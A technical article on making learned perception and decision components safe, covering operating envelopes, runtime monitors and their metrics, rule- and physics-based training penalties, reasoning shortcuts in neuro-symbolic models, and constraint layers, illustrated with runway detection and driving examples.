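# Making learned decision systems trustworthy with prior knowledge, operating limits and runtime monitors

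## The three protections and where each one acts

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Most current examples are neural networks, such as one that finds the runway in an image from an aircraft's camera or one that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. Engineers who use such a component where a mistake can kill people have to show that the whole system is safe enough, and the usual methods for showing this do not suit learned components. They therefore add three protections: prior knowledge built into the model, stated conditions in which the system may use it, and monitors that check it while it runs. A safety case is the structured argument, with evidence, that the resulting system is safe enough for a stated use.

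### Why ordinary verification does not reach a learned component

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write down what the system must do, derive requirements for each part, trace every piece of code to a requirement, and check the code by review, testing and formal analysis. Commercial aviation has worked this way for decades, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that traceability and formal analysis do not apply directly to a neural network, because no engineer specified its behaviour.

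The first difficulty is writing the requirement. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to specify a pedestrian detector in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a group that included Airbus, Thales and the French railway SNCF. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" captures the intent better, but the dictionary explains it by "human", and further definitions never reach anything an engineer could check against pixels. In practice, the labelled training images supply what the definitions lack, so they become part of the specification. They then have to be correct, complete and representative, as a written requirement would, and they can also introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly says in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that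 requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that this behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of instructions and branches that their tests have exercised. Almost every image runs through the same instructions of a neural network, so a handful of tests gives full coverage, which is almost no evidence that the network is correct. Testers can't try every possible image, and it is extremely hard to sort images into classes that the network should treat alike. Mathematical proof can establish some properties, such as that slightly brightening one particular image never changes the output, but Delseny and colleagues found in 2021 that such methods did not scale to large networks.

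The remaining option is to measure accuracy on images held back from training. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show the absence of errors. Testing is even less conclusive for a neural network, because a model with a good score may have learned the geometry of runways or may be relying on the haze and colouring of a particular image collection. The network's confidence scores are also a poor guide, since it can give a wrong answer a high score. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the main reasons why checks before deployment fall short.

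### When each protection acts

Runway detection is a convenient example because several research groups have worked on it. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system with three stages. First, a neural network draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The second stage locates key points inside the box, typically the runway's four corners. The third computes the aircraft's position from those points and can use ordinary geometry instead of a learned model. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels in the key points can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

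Knowledge augmentation acts first, mostly while engineers are still making the model. It means adding rules, physical laws or other prior knowledge to a learned component. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, define the idea as learning from two separate sources, data and knowledge that existed beforehand, and locate four places where the knowledge can enter:

- the training data, as when simulators render approach images from known runway coordinates;
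- the hypothesis set, meaning the family of functions from which training selects one, which the designer narrows by choosing the network's structure;
- the learning algorithm, for example through a penalty during training whenever the model's output breaks a rule;
- the final hypothesis, the trained model, whose outputs engineers can compare with what they already know about the shape of a runway.

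The fourth place to add prior knowledge is the system's output. This happens during operation and is close to monitoring. For example, a rule that corrects an impossible bounding box adds knowledge to the output, and the same rule acts as a monitor if it triggers an alarm.

The operating envelope, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), states the circumstances in which the system may rely on the learned component. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives a small industrial example. For a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds, experts set limits on the brightness of the image, allowed rotations of up to 30° either way, and let the piece sit up to 5 millimetres out of place. The runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues,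 2026) needs a longer statement. The runway must carry its distinctive markings and be fully visible, the light must be clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone runs from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles from the threshold, and the aircraft must be no more than 4° to either side, with its roll within 10°.

Engineers choose these limits and revise them. Bougacha and colleagues extended their own envelope to airports with several runways, because airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. An envelope has an effect only when engineers use it to decide which data to collect and which conditions to test, or when a pilot or a monitor compares it with the actual situation. These uses may require translating the envelope into other terms. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based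 system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) translate conditions on the aircraft into properties of the image.

Runtime monitors act during operation. They watch the component's inputs, internal states, outputs or surroundings, and raise an alarm or intervene. Designers try to keep monitors simple so that they can trust them more than the component. For the runway detector, one monitor could compare the aircraft's measured position with the approach cone, another could compare the image's brightness with that of the training images, and a third could look for a box that jumps across the picture between two frames. Some monitors act on commands instead of perceptions. For example, a safety filter replaces or corrects an action that would take the system out of the set of safe states, such as a steering command towards a wall.

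An alarm that the learned component may be unreliable helps only if the system has a sensible response, called the fallback. The system can stop, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler controller. When an aircraft is landing, for example, the pilot might take over or break off the approach.

The protections can also fail together. Dirt on the lens may spoil both the detector's output and the image that a monitor relies on. When one fault or condition defeats several protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

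### Three regions of the input space

Take the set of all images that the camera could ever deliver. Three regions of it matter, and a different thing fixes each. Engineers write the envelope. The training data determine the training distribution, the region of images that resemble what the model learned from; an image outside it is an out-of-distribution input. The trained model determines its own model scope, the set of inputs on which it is in fact correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model *f* as

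scope(*f*) = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer for input *x*. For a runway detector "equal" needs a tolerance. Dario and colleagues accept a predicted box if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area that the two cover, is at least 0.7, and they count the whole image as an error if the model misses a runway or draws a box where none belongs.

The regions differ in how well we can know them. Position sensors can establish whether the aircraft is in the approach cone. It is much less clear whether an input belongs to the training distribution. When Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened the test images for a classifier of small photographs, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that series marks the point at which the images stop resembling the training data. The model scope is sharply defined, but checking it requires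 the right answer, which the system lacks in flight. The scope is also specific to one model, so it changes when the network is retrained.

The regions can differ in three dangerous ways, so one check is not enough for all of them. An invented runway image illustrates each way.

On a clear day, an aircraft 7° to the side of the centreline is outside the operating envelope, even if the runway looks sharp in the image. The detector may well find the runway, but the system was not designed to work from that position. Comparing the aircraft's measured position with the approach cone is enough to reject the image.

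An image can be inside the written operating envelope and still be unlike the training data. Suppose an aircraft is where it should be, in good light, approaching a pale concrete runway in pale desert sand, but every airport in the training set was surrounded by green fields. The envelope sets no limits on the surroundings, so the image satisfies it, and the model has to extrapolate.

The detector can be wrong even when an image closely resembles hundreds of its training images. On an ordinary approach to an airport among fields, for example, it may draw its box around a taxiway beside the runway. Neither the position check nor a comparison with the training data would reveal the problem. A monitor might catch the error only if it examines what the model computed, in its internal states or its output. An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately, with changes to the image too small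 for a person to notice.

Dario and colleagues assign a separate kind of monitor to each of these mismatches, and they later measured how well the three work together on runway images. Their diagram places the training distribution entirely inside the envelope because regulators recommend that engineers define the envelope first and then gather data to match it. Existing data may fall outside the envelope. Only 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 training images in the original LARD runway collection fell inside their approach cone, and they discarded the rest before training.

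The model can also be right about an unfamiliar image, which is harmless in itself. But if the detector correctly finds the desert runway, a monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar discards a correct answer. Familiarity is therefore an imperfect proxy for correctness in both directions. To measure how imperfect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images, one that never mistakes a familiar image for an unfamiliar one or the reverse, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. It did best when the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median experiment, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

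Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an image in which the network fails to find enough task-relevant features. Such an image may or may not lead to a wrong output, so their term and the definition above do not cover the same inputs.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to any monitor of a perception model. In the simplest version each output is either right or wrong and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. For *n* test inputs:

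- safety gain = (inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects) / *n*
- residual hazard = (inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts) / *n*
- availability cost = (inputs on which the model is right and the monitor rejects) / *n*

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, because the monitor either rejects an error or lets it through. Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong, and its monitor rejects 60 of those errors along with 90 correct outputs. The safety gain is 6% and the residual hazard is 4%, which add up to the detector's 10% error rate.

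| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. If every error counts as an equal hazard, the monitor averts 60 of the component's 100 hazards, so monitor coverage is 60%. Of the 850 outputs the system uses, 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%.

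That last figure is worth computing separately because residual hazard can fall even if the monitor detects errors no better than chance. A monitor that rejected 15% of images at random would on average remove 15 of the 100 errors and bring the residual hazard down to 0.085, but the error rate among accepted outputs would still be 10% (85 of 850). A monitor that rejected everything would reach a residual hazard of zero at an availability cost of 0.90, leaving the aircraft with no runway detector. Nothing distinguishes the accepted errors from the 810 good outputs, so the next stage of the landing system will look for runway corners inside all 850 boxes. A rate of 4.7% per image does not convert directly into accidents per flight hour, since later stages may catch some errors and others do no harm, but it still leaves many errors for the rest of the system to handle.

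Rejections make a system less available, and evaluating a monitor image by image can understate the loss. Guerin and colleagues ran a simulated car whose monitor stopped it whenever the camera image lost contrast or a detected object appeared implausibly. On single images, the monitor had a modest availability cost of 0.065. They then evaluated the same monitor by what happened to the car over 53 simulated drives with various image disturbances. The car was at risk of an accident in 15% of the drives, and the monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced availability by 80%. Part of that loss arose because the simulation ended a drive after one emergency stop; a car that could set off again would lose less. The gap between the two figures still shows that the loss from a false alarm depends heavily on the fallback.

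A rejection can even be dangerous. In another of their tests, a monitor checked candidate landing sites for a drone in trouble. If it rejected a good site and no other was available, the drone opened its parachute where it was, possibly over a road. To capture such effects, Guerin and colleagues define the measures more generally. Each input gets a safety score and a mission score based on the consequences of the system's response. Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it, and can be negative. Residual hazard is how far the average safety score with the monitor falls short of a perfect model's, and availability cost is the average loss in mission score. These measures reduce to the simple counts if the safety score is 0 for an accepted error, the mission score is 0 for a rejected correct output, and both scores are 1 otherwise.

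The simple counts can also penalise a monitor for rejecting images from outside the envelope. If the detector gets the image from 7° off the centreline right and a monitor rejects it, the rejection adds to the availability cost, even though the system should not use that output anyway. The measured availability cost therefore depends on how many such images the test set contains. The three measures describe one monitor on one model, with test data that should represent the conditions of use. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another setting.

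## Teaching a model with rules and physical laws

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of errors a model makes, whereas a monitor can act only on errors already made. Using prior knowledge is most attractive where data are scarce. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car about to collide with another road user, a situation for which developers cannot realistically collect data on real roads. But engineers already know a good deal about such situations, including how far a car travels while braking and that it must stop at a red light.

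### Data, structure and penalties

The simplest method is to change the training examples and leave the training procedure alone. A simulator that follows the laws of motion can produce near-collisions missing from the training data. Developers can also add darkened copies of real photographs and keep the same labels, because they know that dim light doesn't change whether a pedestrian is present. The model receives this knowledge only as examples, so it may fail to learn it, as with any other pattern in the data. The simulator also passes on any mistakes to the model.

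Engineers can also build knowledge into the structure of the network, which limits what training can produce. CoverNet, a network that predicts where a car will go in the next few seconds, chooses from a list of candidate paths. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* that one version generates the candidates with a simple physical model of a steered vehicle, which rules out paths the car could not drive. However, the car's actual path may lie between two candidates, and training cannot remove the resulting error.

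A penalty needs neither new examples nor a new network. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which normally measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Developers add a second term:

L = L_data + λ·L_knowledge

The term L_knowledge grows when an output conflicts with the knowledge, and the developer chooses its weight λ. If λ is very small, the rule has almost no effect on training. If λ is very large, the optimiser can lower the total loss by satisfying the rule even when this makes the outputs match the labels less closely.

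### Turning a law or a rule into a number

Many physical laws are differential equations, and a network's output either satisfies such an equation or misses it by a measurable amount. A car sliding with locked wheels, for example, slows at a constant rate:

dv/dt = −μg

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.8 m/s², and μ is the friction coefficient, roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on ice. If a network predicts the speed at each moment, the residual *r*(*t*) = dv/dt + μg is zero wherever the predicted motion obeys the law. Developers compute the residual at many chosen times and use the average of *r*(*t*)² as L_knowledge.

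Their main advantage is that they need no measured speeds at those times. They still need some data, because the law fits a car that starts at 10 m/s as well as one that starts at 30 m/s, and they need the right μ. From 30 m/s, the car slides about 57 metres on the dry road and about 230 metres on ice. A network trained with the dry-road value could reduce the penalty to zero and still underestimate the sliding distance on ice by more than 170 metres.

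For logical rules, *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced a penalty based on probability. The network gives each label a probability. Treating these as independent, one adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of labels that satisfy the rule, and the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Take the rule "exactly one of two labels is true" and a network that outputs 0.6 and 0.3:

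- only label A is true: 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42
- only label B is true: 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12

The rule holds with probability 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62. The loss falls to 0.10 if training moves the outputs to either 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.95. The penalty is low for any answer that fits the rule, whether or not the answer is correct. Developers can therefore compute it on images without labels, but only the data term depends on which label is correct. Rules that involve many labels have too many combinations to add up one by one, so computing the loss requires automated reasoning software that finds a shorter calculation.

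### What traffic rules added to a path predictor

Manas and colleagues combined several of these methods in a system called SHIFT. A language model turned written traffic rules into short Python programs, which people checked on a sample traffic scene. The rules were to stay on the road, stop at red lights, respect the right of way at yield and stop signs, and give way to pedestrians at crossings. For each training scene, the programs marked which of 415 candidate paths the rules allowed. The network trained first on these marks and then on the paths that drivers had taken. The second stage penalized moving the network's weights away from their first-stage values.

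The recordings came from Boston and Singapore. The network received one second of movement and predicted the next six. Manas and colleagues tested a simpler network, called SNGP, with and without the rules in every condition, so SNGP gives the clearest comparison. The table shows the average distance in metres between its most probable path and the true one, over five training runs.

| Training data → test data | Without rules | With rules | Reduction |
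|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 4.53 | 4.31 | 0.22 |
| Half the data | 4.57 | 4.41 | 0.16 |
| A tenth of the data | 5.00 | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| Boston → Boston | 4.50 | 4.39 | 0.11 |
| Singapore → Singapore | 4.43 | 4.35 | 0.08 |
| Boston → Singapore | 4.82 | 4.65 | 0.17 |
| Singapore → Boston | 5.36 | 5.17 | 0.19 |

The rules helped in every condition, and most when the networks were trained on a tenth of the data. Networks trained in a single city benefited more in the other city than in the one they were trained in. But the gains were modest. In Boston, the network trained in Singapore did 0.86 metres worse than the one trained locally, and the rules closed 0.19 metres of that gap. Some of the gap may be due to having less training data, since only about 39% of the scenes come from Singapore.

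For SHIFT, trained on all the data, adding the rules reduced the error only from 4.22 to 4.15 metres. Most of its advantage over the simpler network came from a better treatment of uncertainty. The stop rules alone reduced the error to 4.10 metres, while the rule about staying on the road raised it slightly to 4.25. Perhaps the model had already learned this rule from the recordings, since drivers rarely leave the road. Manas and colleagues say the road rule made the model's probabilities fit better, but the measure they cite rose from 3.19 to 3.20, and lower is better. All these figures measure how close the predictions came to what drivers did, not how often a predicted path runs a red light, which a safety case would also need.

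### Penalties without guarantees and training that fails

The penalty applies only during training. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of models that combine networks with logic, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note that a network trained with the semantic loss does not use the rule when making predictions. Even if the loss reached zero on the training data, the network might break the rule on test inputs or unfamiliar ones. A reasoning layer that enforces the rule on every output avoids this, but it has a drawback that the next section covers.

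In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, and its average can hide serious violations. Suppose the rule holds with probability 0.999 on 9,990 training images and with probability 0.01 on the other ten. The average semantic loss looks excellent at about 0.006, but the network almost certainly breaks the rule on those ten images. The average is of little use if they are the only images with a child behind a parked car.

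Physics penalties can also stop a network from learning the right solution. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks on equations for convection, reaction and diffusion. The networks learned very simple problems well but failed on slightly harder ones. They were large enough to represent the correct solutions, but the physics penalty made the loss very hard to minimise.

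Worse, the loss may be low when this happens. In a simple case of convection, a steady wind carries smoke along without spreading it. A network might predict a cloud with the right shape and speed, but with a density that shrinks each second by 1% of its starting value. The residual is never more than 0.01, so its square is never more than 0.0001. Yet after 100 seconds the predicted cloud has vanished, while the real one is as dense as it was at the start. The loss measures the violation at each moment separately, but small violations in the same direction add up over time.

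Researchers have since proposed several remedies, but they disagree about the cause. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) suggests training on a short stretch of time and continuing from where it ends, or starting with an easy part of the problem and gradually adding the rest. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) attributes the failures to equations with high-order derivatives, which amplify the noise in a network's early predictions. It replaces the fixed-weight penalty with constrained optimisation and reports improvements of several orders of magnitude on benchmark problems. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) disputes the common view that training settles in the wrong local minimum of the loss. It argues that training stops too early in the same basin as the correct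 solution, and that 64-bit arithmetic lets it continue. Whichever explanation is right, a small residual is weak evidence of a correct solution, so developers have to compare the output with measurements or with a conventional numerical solver.

### Testing whether the knowledge arrived and whether it helped

Training may leave a model's behaviour unchanged, or the model may follow the new knowledge and still fail at its task. Grundt, Rakow and colleagues (2025), in *What does AI need to know to drive*, devised a test that separates these cases. It starts with a model that fails a requirement. Developers train it further on the knowledge and then run the old and new models through the same simulated scenarios, with monitors that check three things:

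1. Does the new model behave as the knowledge demands, in the situations that the knowledge describes?
2. Does it pass every test of the requirement that the old model passed?
3. Does it pass all the tests of the requirement?

| Follows the knowledge | Keeps old successes | Meets the requirement | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The knowledge is relevant in this scenario |
| yes | yes | no | It is partly relevant if the model passes more tests than before, otherwise irrelevant |
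| yes | no | no | It may contradict what the model had learned; compare the number of tests passed |
| no | yes | yes | The knowledge may be inconsistent, since the model succeeds without following it |
| no | yes | no | Check the knowledge, the size of the model and the amount of training |
| no | no | no | The model has changed for the worse in places; check the consistency of the knowledge first |

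The other two combinations cannot occur, because a model that has lost an old success has failed a test of the requirement.

Grundt and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to stop between 2 and 15 metres from an obstacle, starting 70 to 100 metres away at 10 to 30 m/s. The first model received only the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. It passed on dry roads but hit the obstacle on wet and icy ones. They then added friction to the model's inputs, trained it on roads with different friction, and used the three checks to see whether it had learned to adjust its braking to friction. After fewer than 500,000 training steps, it passed every wet test and over half of the icy ones, but now failed some dry ones. The checks suggested that it needed more training. After a million steps it passed every test, which indicates that the knowledge about friction was relevant.

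The same procedure exposed misleading knowledge. Accident statistics link rear-end collisions to poor visibility, so Grundt and colleagues trained another model that received visibility instead of friction. It learned to brake as if on ice whenever visibility was poor. It passed on icy roads in poor visibility and on dry roads in good visibility, but failed every test on icy roads in good visibility or dry roads in poor visibility. A model that received the speed of surrounding traffic failed in the same way. Both models had learned the correlations they were given, which sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The procedure rated this knowledge as partly relevant because each model passed more tests than the first model.

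The case study has weak points. Grundt and colleagues record the second check as passed for the under-trained model and for the two that learned correlations, although each failed dry-road tests that the first model had passed. Adding friction also changed both the model's inputs and its training data, so the comparison does not show whether either change alone would have been enough.

The simulation's physics is questionable. Its equations add the effect of friction to the braking that the model commands, but on a real road friction limits how hard a car can brake. The simulated car can slow by about 9 m/s² on ice, and it stops from 30 m/s within the 100 metres available. A real car with a friction coefficient of 0.2 would need about 230 metres. A model can therefore pass all three checks and still crash on a real icy road, because the model, the training and the tests share the same mistaken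 assumption. Grundt and colleagues do say that the strength of an indication depends on how well the simulation matches reality.

### Right actions with the wrong concepts

Behaviour tests can also miss a model that follows a rule but attaches the wrong meaning to the words in it. This problem affects systems in which a network extracts concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian" from an image, and a fixed logical rule then derives the action. Developers usually label only the action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the network achieves the best possible score on the labels using concepts that do not match the real ones.

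One example is the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". Each scene has only a red light, only a pedestrian, both or neither, and the network predicts one of these four combinations.

| True scene | Correct action | Predicted combinations that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | 3 |
| Both | stop | 3 |

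If the network treats all scenes with the same true combination alike, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map true combinations to predicted ones. Of these, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 reproduce every stop and go label. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including one that predicts a red light whenever the correct action is to stop and never predicts a pedestrian. More training images do not help, because all 27 mappings give the correct action for every possible scene.

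A shortcut does no harm when only the action matters, but it can cause harm when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance with an extra rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on towards them. The explanations are also wrong, because the car stops for a pedestrian but the stated reason is a red light. Even a mathematical proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would cover only what the network labels "pedestrian", which might not be pedestrians.

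There are far fewer shortcuts if the network computes each concept only from its own evidence. "Red light" can then depend only on whether there is a red light, and "pedestrian" only on whether there is a pedestrian. An empty scene must produce "go", so both concepts must be off when their objects are absent. A scene with only a red light must produce "stop", and since "pedestrian" is off, "red light" must be on. By the same argument, "pedestrian" must be on when there is a pedestrian, so only the intended mapping remains.

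This needs suitable data, because if every pedestrian in the training set appears beside a red light, nothing forces the network to activate the pedestrian concept. It also needs a way to separate the evidence for each concept. That is easy when each concept has its own picture, but a street scene is a single image, and finding the part that shows a pedestrian is most of what the network was supposed to learn.

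In experiments, networks usually took shortcuts when nothing prevented it. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every pair of digits, but only the sums were labelled. Among 30 highly accurate networks of each kind, between 83% and 100% had learned wrong digits. When the networks had to read each digit from its own picture, none learned wrong digits. When they were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, the shortcuts returned even with separate pictures, because a network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right.

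They also tested real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect result. Trained on actions alone, the system scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. When it was also trained on concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. The concept labels for left turns were poor, and adding them did not help.

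### Remedies for shortcuts and their limits

Marconato and colleagues give formulas for how many mappings remain after each remedy. For the stop rule, the formulas give the following numbers, where 1 would mean that only the intended mapping is left.

| Remedy | Mappings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Action labels only |
| Reconstruction: a second network must be able to redraw the image from the concepts | 6 | A network that can redraw street scenes |
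| A second task, the ambulance rule | 4 | Labelled emergency scenes |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a red light and scenes with only a pedestrian | 3 | Some labelling by hand |
| Each concept from its own evidence | 1 | Separable evidence and varied data |

Reconstruction forces different scenes to have different descriptions, but they can still be wrong. A network that always swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" loses no information. The ambulance rule ensures that the network reports pedestrians correctly, because the action in an emergency depends only on them, but the network may still get "red light" wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and of concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

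Combining remedies works better, though not for every system. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, no single remedy was enough for any of the three systems. Combining reconstruction, concept labels and a term that encourages the network to use all the digits raised the concept score from below 1 to 96 and 98 in two of them. The third, which used the semantic loss, reached only 47, although its action scores were nearly perfect throughout. Training on a second task worked better where one was available. Networks that learned to predict both the sum and the product of two digits scored at least 98 on the digits themselves, whichever system they used.

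Work from 2026 tries to get the same effect with less labelling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example of each concept to choose between mappings that fit the labels equally well. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into one matrix and find that how the logic connects to the network matters a great deal. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background facts about how concepts relate, and reports gains only where those facts resolve an ambiguity that the labels leave. For the stop rule, knowing that a light cannot be red and green at once would not help to tell red lights from pedestrians.

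Where the ambiguity remains, the network could express it, but many systems cannot because they give each concept an independent probability. Suppose a network has determined that a scene contains a red light or a pedestrian, but not which one. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.25, and the system assigns a 25% chance to "go". Training penalises this error, which pushes the network to give one of the two a high probability. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes earlier research that identified this independence assumption as an obstacle to noticing shortcuts. A 2025 system called NeSy-DM replaces the independent probabilities with a diffusion model, which can represent "one or the other". A runtime monitor could then treat the unresolved choice as a warning before anyone reuses the concepts for a different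 rule.

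## Enforcing rules on outputs and looking up knowledge in use

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can still break that rule in use. Two other methods apply knowledge while the system runs. A constraint layer corrects any output that breaks a rule, ideally by changing it to the nearest output that satisfies all the rules. Engineers can also store the knowledge explicitly, for example as a collection of traffic rules, and have the system look it up when choosing an action.

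### Correcting an impossible output

Suppose a detector scores every label from 0 to 1 and reports those above 0.5. For one traffic light it gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.6, so it reports both. A light cannot be red and green at once, so a constraint layer has to drop at least one label. The rule does not determine which, so the choice depends on how the designer defines the "nearest" output that satisfies the rule.

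| Way of correcting | Result |
|---|---|
| Change as few labels as possible | A tie, since dropping either label is one change |
| Change the scores as little as possible | Red |
| Delete the impossible combination and rescale the others | Red 62%, green 23%, neither 15% |
| Go through the labels one at a time, starting with green | Green |
| Keep the label on which the detector is usually more reliable, say green | Green |

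The third method is a semantic probabilistic layer. If the two scores are independent probabilities, "red only" has probability 0.32, "green only" 0.12, "neither" 0.08 and "both" 0.48. For every input, the layer sets the probability of "both" to zero and divides the others by their sum, here 0.52. The semantic loss uses the same sum, and the two methods share the drawback that they need a lot of computation when many labels depend on each other.

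The fourth method, described in *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), is a faster layer that goes through the labels in an order chosen by the developer. It keeps a label if the labels already settled allow it, and otherwise changes that label's scores just enough to satisfy the rules. If it starts with green, it accepts "green" and then has to drop "red", even though the detector scored red higher. An older layer, CCN+, also corrects labels in sequence, and *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) notes that a different order produces a different layer.

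The output in every row except the unresolved tie obeys the rule. But if the light is green, correcting the output to "red" turns a half-right answer into a completely wrong one.

### What enforcement did on real roads

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested several of these corrections on 22 dashcam videos of about eight minutes each. Human annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and given it labels, from a set of 41, for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues added 243 rules, leaving out any that people can break, such as that pedestrians should use crossings. Of these rules, 214 forbid giving a particular pair of labels to the same box. Others require, for example, that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2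 trillion to just under 5 million.

They then trained six detectors without the rules. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever the threshold for reporting a label, and all six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. The more accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer rules. The 90% figure may overstate the problem, because many of the violations could be boxes for which the detector reported no labels. Such a box breaks two rules, since every box must contain some road user or light and nearly all of these must have a location. The average prediction also broke about two rules.

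The next table gives scores for the most accurate of the six detectors. The score is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here, a predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Use of the rules | Score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
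| Output corrected with the fewest label changes | 30.56 | 0% |
| Output corrected according to the reliability of each label | 30.78 | 0% |
| Penalty in training and reliability-based correction | 31.81 | 0% |

Correcting as few labels as possible lowered the scores of all six detectors by 0.16 to 0.40 points. Accounting for the detector's reliability on each label avoided this loss but never gained more than 0.18 points. The training penalty produced almost all of the gain in accuracy, while the correction produced all of the compliance with the rules. The corrections took about a millisecond at most, so speed was not an obstacle. The best combination never broke a rule but scored only 32 out of 100.

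The rules can also expose mistakes in the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues had to discard the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car, because some human labels contradicted it. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) instead used 251 rules to check the human labels in *ROAD-Waymo*, a larger successor with American streets. After four rounds, they had corrected 6,276 of about 54,000 annotated tracks. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses the original rules to test robustness, examining whether small changes to an image make a network break rules that it had satisfied.

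### Newer layers and wrong rules

The 2026 layers handle larger problems and more kinds of output. Konathala and colleagues tested theirs on maps from a computer game, where a network predicts the lowest-weight path between opposite corners from an image of the map. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, the plain network produced a connected path to the goal only 6.4% of the time. With the layer, it always produced one, while earlier layers that guarantee compliance ran out of time. However, only 12.1% of the paths produced with the layer had the lowest weight, compared with 5.1% for the plain network. Such errors are mild in a game, but could be much worse if a detector gave a permissible but false label.

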